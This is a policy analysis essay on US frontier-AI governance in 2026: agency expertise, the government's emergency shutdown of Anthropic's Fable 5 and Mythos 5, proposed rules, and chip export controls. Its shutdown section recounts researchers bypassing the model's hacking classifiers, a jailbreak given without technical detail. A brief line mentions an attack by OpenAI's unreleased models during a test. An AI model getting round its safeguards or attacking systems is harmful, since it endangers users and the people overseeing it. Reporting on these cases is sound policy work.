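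Employees are another source of information, but many have little legal protection. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and releasing a model as good at hacking as Mythos without warning anyone would probably have been legal. California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to deal with such risks. Winter and Bullock want Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law.

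Winter and Bullock would also fund more testing, secure channels between agencies and with allies, and standards that help companies protect their model weights from foreign spies. Where rules are necessary, they want an agency to be able to update them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and it had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. A regulator could have changed the threshold quickly, whereas the legislature would have had to pass another law. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to leave state AI laws alone until it has decided on a federal approach, so that the country isn't left without either.

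On this view, companies would bear little of the cost because they would mostly pass on information they already have. Taxpayers would pay for the staff, testing and secure systems. Winter and Bullock think the government should spend almost without limit. They argue that the transition to advanced AI matters so much that even a 5% chance of improving it would justify the expense.

That argument leaves out the chance of doing harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 million buys a 5% chance of avoiding a $100 billion disaster. The expected gain is $5 billion, or fifty times the cost. If the new capacity also creates a 5% chance that officials impose a bad rule that costs the economy $100 billion, the expected gain disappears. The price of the programme hardly matters compared with whether expertise makes good decisions more likely than bad ones. Winter and Bullock accept that governments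 should be wary of measures that backfire, but they think their own proposals are unlikely to.

Industry would also bear some of the burden. Egan and colleagues point out that people who can test frontier models have the same skills as people who train them, so the government would be hiring from the same small pool of talent as the companies. Security standards could also become expensive for companies if the government made them a condition of federal contracts, as Winter and Bullock suggest.

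The programme's timing is a bigger problem. Winter and Bullock published it on April 20, 2026, less than eight weeks before the Fable shutdown. If institutions take years to build, work had to start around 2023 to be much use by June 2026. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may no longer be enough once dangerous systems are imminent, which could be in 2027 according to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast.

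### What the reformers wanted to build

Congress could have started by building its own expertise. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh proposes a Joint Select Committee on AGI. A small group of the best-informed members of both houses would spend two years investigating what the companies are doing and how the country should prepare for very rapid progress. They would have specialist staff and could subpoena company leaders, even for confidential information. Marsh thinks the existing committees are too large and too busy for this. Many policy ideas had unclear effects when examined through scenarios, and the committee was one of only two specific proposals that Marsh was entirely comfortable with. The other was preparing to track AI chips and limit their use.

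Such a committee would probably produce more understanding than legislation, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count. But subpoenas would give the government a way to get answers from unwilling companies, which CAISI lacks.

Agencies have a different problem, in that they pay less than AI companies. Egan and colleagues found that the highest salary in the 2025 budget request covering CAISI's predecessor was $164,000. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a role on its evaluation team. Marsh lists several legal ways around this. The government could use the Defense Production Act to set up a reserve of outside experts, appoint consultants directly, or borrow people from universities and nonprofits that keep paying most of their salary. Marsh would put the best recruits in small teams with a wide remit, since talented people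 are unlikely to come if they have to work under senior officials who know little about AI. Hiring only people who share the administration's politics would also lead to poor thinking.

In November 2025, Egan and colleagues found several gaps in the government's preparation for AI emergencies. Federal agencies had a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, but none that covered the wider range of AI failures. A law protecting companies that shared cyber threat information with the government had lapsed on September 30. Early that year, the administration had dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, while they were still examining Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications networks.

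The board had shown the value of an outside investigation. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud systems, and Microsoft then published a mistaken account of the cause. The board blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft and the company's inadequate security culture. But its members worked part-time, completed only three major investigations and could not compel anyone to cooperate. Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and subpoena power. Congress has been less ambitious. In July 2026 the House passed a defence bill that would create an AI incident reporting programme, but only within the Defense Department, and the Senate had not yet begun debating its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

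IFP made its recommendations after more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to prepare for slowing automated AI research, but its proposals on expertise would be useful with or without a slowdown. It wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, 184 staff and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Some staff would work inside the companies, where they could see major research projects and the models that employees use before public release. CAISI would also organise outside evaluators and help pay for safety research at the companies.

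IFP proposed that Commerce lead on frontier AI, the National Security Agency (NSA) help companies with security and the Treasury deal with risks to the financial system. Intelligence agencies would set up a joint centre on Chinese technology, combining human sources, intercepted communications and counterintelligence. Its analysts would warn when Chinese AI became dangerous or chips got past export controls. Washington justified much of its AI policy by the need to stay ahead of China, so it had good reason to find out how large its lead was.

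IFP also wants companies to publish much more about how far AI has taken over their research, such as how often people check the AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how much better the internal models are than the public ones. These disclosures would be voluntary. Congress would require disclosure only on safety, such as risk plans, serious incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave. The FRONTIER Act, one bill that IFP discusses, would give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including one that involved a model only their employees use.

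The bill that has advanced furthest, from California Republican Jay Obernolte, is more modest. It would make CAISI permanent so that each new administration does not have to start again. The House science committee approved it on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill provides $20 million a year, which Transformer describes as the most that House rules allowed. Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million.

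| | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
| Obernolte's bill | $20m | Not specified |
| Egan and colleagues' proposal | $59.2m | 100 |
| IFP's proposal | At least $84m | 184 |
| UK institute, fiscal 2026 | $88m | More than three times CAISI's |

More than half of Egan and colleagues' budget would go to staff, at about $342,000 each including overheads, and only $5 million to computing power. Even the largest of these budgets is tiny next to the $320 billion that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest in AI in 2025.

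Like the forecasters, some of these reformers have close ties to each other. Bullock commented on a draft of Egan and colleagues' report and is the main expert in Transformer's article, and Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving. But support also comes from well outside this circle. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, recommended $50–100 million a year for CAISI. In January, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a congressional committee that he wanted CAISI to concentrate on technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By July he was telling the same committee that CAISI could use more resources for testing models.

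### Would a better informed government have acted better?

More money would not have been enough, because in 2026 the White House repeatedly overrode or ignored the experts it already had. In April it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had realised Burns used to work at Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Days before the government forced Fable 5 offline, CAISI seems to have tested it, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

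Burns's removal suggests that higher salaries may not solve the hiring problem. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked at a frontier company, and the British government treats recruiting them as a measure of its institute's success. If experience at the wrong company disqualifies a candidate, Washington may be unable to hire the right people whatever salary it offers.

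Authority over AI also moved away from Commerce, where IFP wanted it. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. About a week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to Kratsios and the national cyber director. This may give CAISI the direct line that IFP asked for, and ABC News found people who hope it will also bring more money. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. That would be easier now that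 CAISI has stopped publishing.

The best evidence that expertise can still help is Britain's institute. It has no regulatory powers either, yet American companies credit it with finding flaws in their models, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. An American office of that size, set up in 2023, would probably have improved decisions that depend on technical facts, such as how serious a gap in a model's safeguards is, but it would have helped less with those that depend on who can influence the president.

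More expertise could also make a government too quick to intervene, an objection Winter and Bullock consider. They reply that tests, reporting duties and better hiring give nobody the power to ban a model, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. The Fable shutdown supports them on one point, because the administration used existing export law while its testing office was tiny, so a lack of expertise had not held it back. Experts who had studied Fable for months might have suggested a narrower restriction, but they might also have found reasons to act against other models.

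A government with AI expertise might also use it to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because of this risk. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Marsh considers the danger minor, arguing that the US is fairly resistant to coups and that much of the risk comes from company leaders acting in secret. But Marsh offers little evidence about coups, and secrecy among company leaders is a reason to watch them more closely, which does not show that the risk from the government is small.

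It matters which part of government has the expertise, because members of a select committee would share what they learned across both parties and both houses, whereas officials who report only to the White House share it with one side. IFP's intelligence proposals are probably the easiest to abuse. Under them, the FBI, the NSA and the CIA would help companies with software monitoring, physical surveillance and counterintelligence, and a president with a grudge against a company could exploit the agencies' access to it. IFP's own criteria for a good policy include not creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

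An agency short of experts may also turn to AI to do their work, which carries its own risks. Egan and colleagues note that even leading researchers cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. Officials who relied on one in an emergency might therefore not notice its mistakes. A system that works perfectly could also be dangerous, because it may carry out an illegal order that a civil servant could refuse. Winter and Bullock suggest developing benchmarks for how reliably a system refuses such orders, and banning officials from using any system that does badly. The government would also need people who can run those tests.

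## Should binding rules have come before the first emergency shutdown of a model?

Binding rules would probably have made the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 more orderly, but it is much less clear that they would have prevented it. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, so officials had about as much warning as most of the proposed rules would have given them. But they had no agreed way to judge how serious a flaw in those safeguards was, and no procedure for acting on that judgment.

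### The shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

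Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and several private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards before the launch. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic warned at launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around some of them. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Trump's instructions, and at 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models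 off for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they negotiated with officials for more than two weeks. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

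In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick described by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick added that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

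### Security or politics?

Administration officials say the danger was real and Anthropic did not take it seriously. One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and officials believed the bypass gave Fable's users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. They already doubted Anthropic's judgement. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat. Some reports also linked the shutdown to fears that a Chinese group could reach Mythos through the new bypass, but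 that claim rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, says that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release and that the bypass was minor. When the company repeated Amazon's work, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and even its small Haiku 4.5 model could match the most worrying result. A group of cybersecurity experts made a similar argument in an open letter. The comparison with weaker models is useful but not conclusive, because a weak model may recognise a flaw when shown where to look but be unable to find it unaided in a large program.

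Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity behind the June order, though his own argument does not depend on it. He notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. A senior Pentagon official called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the shutdown, but the same Axios article reports that officials resented Anthropic for enlisting a cybersecurity expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat".

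Both explanations are probably partly right. In late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers, although the two had no comparable feud. This suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But Anthropic received an emergency order after a day of angry phone calls, rather than a request, so mistrust may well explain why the government treated it so harshly.

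### What earlier rules would have changed

Earlier rules could have given officials notice, before a model's release, of what it could do, and set criteria for deciding when a flaw justified a restriction. They could also have guaranteed due process, so that the company would see the evidence against it and have a chance to respond or appeal.

| Rules | Status on June 12, 2026 | Notice | Criteria | Due process |
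|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Revoked | Yes | No | No |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Mostly to the state | For very large harms | In state courts only |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Public reports | No | In state courts only |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Framework unfinished | Voluntary | Classified | No |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Yes | If regulators wrote them | Partly |

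Biden's order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that no known model had passed when he signed the order in 2023. Developers had to report their safety test results, their training plans and how they protected the weights to the Commerce Department. The tests covered bypasses of the kind that Amazon reported in June 2026. If Trump had kept the order, officials and companies would have had two and a half years of practice discussing such results, and might have agreed on which flaws were serious. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common standard for this might have averted the export controls.

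Officials would not have learned much more about Fable under the order, though, because Anthropic had shared the model voluntarily and Amazon found the bypass only after the release. The order also gave the government no power to stop a release, so an official who wanted Fable offline would still have had to find another law to use.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further. The bill, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that crossed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued a company that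 failed to do so and asked a court to intervene.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. His objection was reasonable, but the most capable models had nearly always been the largest in the years before the veto, so the bill's focus was a sensible guess. Mythos, a large general-purpose model, later supported that guess. SB 1047 would have required the attorney general to persuade a judge before restricting Fable, and nothing in Amazon's report came close to a critical harm. But no state law could have stopped the federal government from using export controls.

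SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept mostly the disclosure rules. Legislators dropped the audits, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the duty of reasonable care. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects some whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). SB 53 had been in force for five months when the government acted against Fable, and it made little visible difference. A bypass that had caused no injury probably did not count as an incident Anthropic had to report.

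The law also lets companies publish very little. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, gives the example of xAI. The company complies with a bare-bones safety plan, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that AI could end humanity. Bullock says California has no realistic way to demand a better plan.

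Trump's order of June 2 was more relevant to Fable, but the agencies had not yet carried it out when Anthropic released the model on June 9. The White House told them to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and let the head of the NSA decide which models needed special treatment. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials would also help choose which partners received those models after a voluntary 30-day review, which an earlier draft had set at 90 days. The agencies had until August 1 to design all this.

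Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable would be the order's first test case, and officials later accused the company of failing to "honor" the order. But the framework is voluntary and nobody has written it yet, so the company could hardly have violated it. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip controls in the Biden administration, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the shutdown showed that the voluntary scheme is mandatory in practice.

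The finished framework may not have made the rules much clearer. The White House completed it in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies may learn the threshold in private, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it fairly. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A full 30-day review would have kept Fable from the public longer than the shutdown did, but would have done less damage because customers would not yet have been relying on the model.

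The Great American AI Act came closest to the binding rules that were missing. Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft on June 4, five days before Fable's release. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would, among other things, require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would inspect these developers twice a year.

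Bullock calls the draft the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier AI, mainly because federal agencies could keep adding detail. They could, for example, set a minimum standard for safety plans or ban conflicts of interest among auditors. They could probably also have written criteria for judging flaws in safeguards. But Bullock points out that the draft leaves unclear what happens if an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, and Bullock thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed that part.

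The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19 Trahan outlined changes that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Obernolte had not agreed to them by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). For now, the main federal arrangement is an accord Trump signed with AI company leaders in September. It is voluntary, but it includes outside audits and leaves room for later regulation (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

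None of these measures set out a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, although the need for one was foreseeable. People had been getting past chatbots' safeguards since ChatGPT came out in 2022, and the software industry already had a common system for scoring ordinary security flaws. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft began drafting a scale for jailbreaks only after the Fable dispute. Anthropic's version rates a technique by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A company has an interest in a lenient scale, so the government should have a large say in the final version. It could have started drafting a scale in 2023, when it set up its testing institute.

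### Who should be able to stop a release?

Bullock argues that the government had to improvise because Congress had given it no suitable law. Officials who feared a dangerous model had to use powers meant for other purposes, and the company had no established way to respond. Zvi Mowshowitz and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, broadly agree with Bullock about the gap that deregulation left. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, also called the directive a failure to adhere to the rule of law.

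The government based its order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it is unclear whether the law authorizes such an order. Officials can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. But when a foreigner types a question into a model running on an American server, the software never leaves the country. McGuire says the Biden administration exempted most controls on emerging technology from the rule about foreigners inside the US because it worried about the effect on business. The Fable directive had no exceptions for employees, although The Memo's *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (2026) says the Biden administration's 2025 control on the weights of the largest closed models did.

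Officials have also given conflicting accounts of the power they now hold. Lutnick wrote that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July after negotiating with the government, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Fortune (2026) describes the result as a licensing regime that the government officially denies having.

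A statute might not have restrained this administration. The June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but ten days later Lutnick demanded a licence under a different law. An Anthropic customer challenged the directive in court on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, and few courts would have decided the case that quickly. A useful law would therefore need to limit the use of export controls against models and provide for a very fast appeal.

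Early rules could also have been badly designed. Regulators in 2023 used computing power as a rough measure of danger, but developers have since learned to get much more out of the same amount of computing. Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI helped write New York's and Illinois's AI laws, and a reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast therefore expects them to put up less resistance to similar federal rules. Consulting the companies may be sensible because they know the technology best, but it could also produce rules that require little more than they already do. Rasser replies that having no agency did not prevent regulatory capture. In June, one company's unverified claim about another company's product determined government policy. He wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers designed for the purpose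 and protection from both industry and political pressure.

The policy writer Dean Ball objects to licensing itself. Ball worked briefly on AI policy for the Trump administration in 2025 and has since become one of its fiercest critics. He thinks a licence gives officials too much power over a technology that people increasingly need to work and speak. Officials could use that power to punish a company they dislike or to demand favours. Lutnick's warning that he could bring back the restrictions shows how this might happen. Some proposals would give the government even more control. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require AI companies to renew a federal charter every ten years, and Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more.

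Ball would rather have the government authorise private organisations to set standards and inspect developers. Companies that chose to join would receive some protection from lawsuits, and the government could withdraw approval from an organisation that was too lenient. These organisations could pay enough to hire people CAISI cannot afford. The Great American AI Act's private auditors are similar, except that companies could not opt out.

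The weakness of private verification is that the companies pay the inspectors. Bullock warns that under Illinois's audit law, auditors may compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Federal rules on conflicts of interest could help, but they would need a competent regulator to enforce them, so the government would still need expertise. A private certificate also might not protect a company from the president. Lutnick sent the letter even though private testers had already examined Fable's safeguards.

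The objections to licensing are stronger than the objections to reporting rules and audits, which let the government learn about a model without giving it a veto over every release. But reporting rules and audits are not enough for emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. However, it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might therefore not have covered Amazon's discovery, or the July attack by OpenAI's unreleased models, which began inside a test.

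A better emergency law would cover flaws that testers find before anyone exploits them. It could let officials restrict a model for a week or two if they showed the company their evidence and chose the narrowest measure that dealt with the danger. An independent panel would have to approve any extension. Fable already passed blocked requests to an older model, so officials might have asked Anthropic to send all security-related requests there while it repaired the classifier. Such a law would have given Anthropic a fairer hearing in June, and it would still let officials act within hours if another company wrongly insisted that its model was safe.

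## Should chip sales to China have been restricted more, or less?

Export law mostly applies to goods, though the government stretched it to take Fable offline. Since 2022, Washington has used it to keep advanced AI chips out of China. It probably should have restricted them more, and far more consistently. Chinese companies kept getting American computing power by buying chips designed to fit under the limits, smuggling better ones or renting them abroad. But closing these routes earlier would probably have lengthened the American lead by months rather than years, and forecasters who want a treaty with China disagree about whether a longer lead would help.

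### How China kept getting American chips

The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both how fast it could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The second limit matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed legal because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, less than half the top speed of Nvidia's best chip. Industry experts expected the H800 to take only 10–30% longer on some AI tasks, according to Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules*. Tencent thought it would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. Some of this leniency was deliberate, because officials worried that a sudden shock would push China to give up American chips altogether.

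In October 2023 the Biden administration dropped the data-exchange test and restricted chips by computing power alone. It also extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (The Straits Times' *How the US will cut off China from more AI chips*). Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, so it runs finished models well. In 2024 roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, most of them designed to stay under the thresholds, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip (Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*).

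Smugglers have brought chips into China that Nvidia could not sell there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had moved in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. That would be about a third of the computing power in the country. Epoch AI made one estimate from indictments and press investigations of missing chips, and another from the number of Chinese dealers and how much each one sells. The two roughly agree, but the 90% range for the combined figure runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the known diversion cases comes from two of them, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and prosecutors have not proved most of the allegations in court. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and its central guess was a quarter.

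Trade records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. Until November 2026, export controls covered where a chip went and who bought it, but mostly not who used it over the internet. Much of the renting took place in Southeast Asia. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

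The Biden administration knew about this. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the January 2025 diffusion rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them.

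When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it offered no replacement and accidentally cast doubt on an older restriction. The Commerce Department had moved its 2023 restriction on Chinese subsidiaries into the same part of the regulations, so some sellers could conclude that a Chinese company's Malaysian branch no longer needed a licence. On May 31, 2026, the department announced that the 2023 restriction had applied all along, according to The National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports one industry source's guess that hundreds of thousands of top chips had gone to such subsidiaries in the meantime. Nvidia said that a separate letter had barred it from making these sales. The department did not require anyone to stop using chips they already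 had.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, described a wider failure of enforcement to the Senate Banking Committee in June. He testified that the Commerce Department was on course to add fewer foreign companies to its trade blacklist in 2026 than in any year of the past decade (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). In 2025 the department had briefly extended the blacklist to any company at least half-owned by a blacklisted one. It shelved that rule after China threatened to retaliate, so a blacklisted company could again buy through an affiliate.

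### The H20 and H200 reversals

Trump lifted the 2025 ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China after lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang met Trump in the Oval Office that July and argued that the US was handing a huge market to Chinese rivals. Within days, Nvidia announced that sales could resume (The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*). China then restricted imports of the chip.

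In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to China, reportedly in part because Huawei's chips had improved. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, replied that Huawei had obtained the improved chip illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because the company would have to rely on Chinese factories, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. If he is right, Huawei's improvement came from evading the export controls, and the administration was wrong to treat it as evidence that the controls had failed.

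The January 2026 rule limited H200 sales to China to half of what American customers bought. Researchers cited in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) estimated that China could still buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year. Sellers had to find out who would use the chips, but Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could check this once the chips were in China.

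The Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by the end of May, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company in January 2025. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000.

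By May no H200s had reached China, and in July a Commerce official described shipments as very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the three months to October, but Nvidia then stopped shipping even the chips Washington had approved, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). For most of the year, the main limit on H200 sales was probably Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy them.

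### The Nvidia affair

Washington restricted rented computing only after a scandal. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Financial Times then reported that she had been in a romantic relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not a relative. He admitted to infidelity and resigned from Nvidia on November 12. The chairman ruled out a return five days later, but the board brought Jensen Huang back on November 23 after Trump had lobbied for it in public and in private. WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled* (2026) reports that Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

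Nobody has publicly established that Alice Huang was a spy. The Attorney General said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, Singapore said it had investigated her but not for espionage, and China called the allegation groundless (Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*). Megaspeed's purchases matter more for chip policy. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments are criminally investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to Chinese companies, which the company denies doing. On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026)).

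A US official and other sources told ABC News that Trump was briefed on the relationship in the fall of 2025 and took no action at the time, according to WOKV's *Timeline of the stunning fall and comeback of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). On December 8 Trump approved the H200 sales that Jensen Huang had lobbied for. This sequence doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, but a president with that warning had good reason to ask for an independent review before approving the sales.

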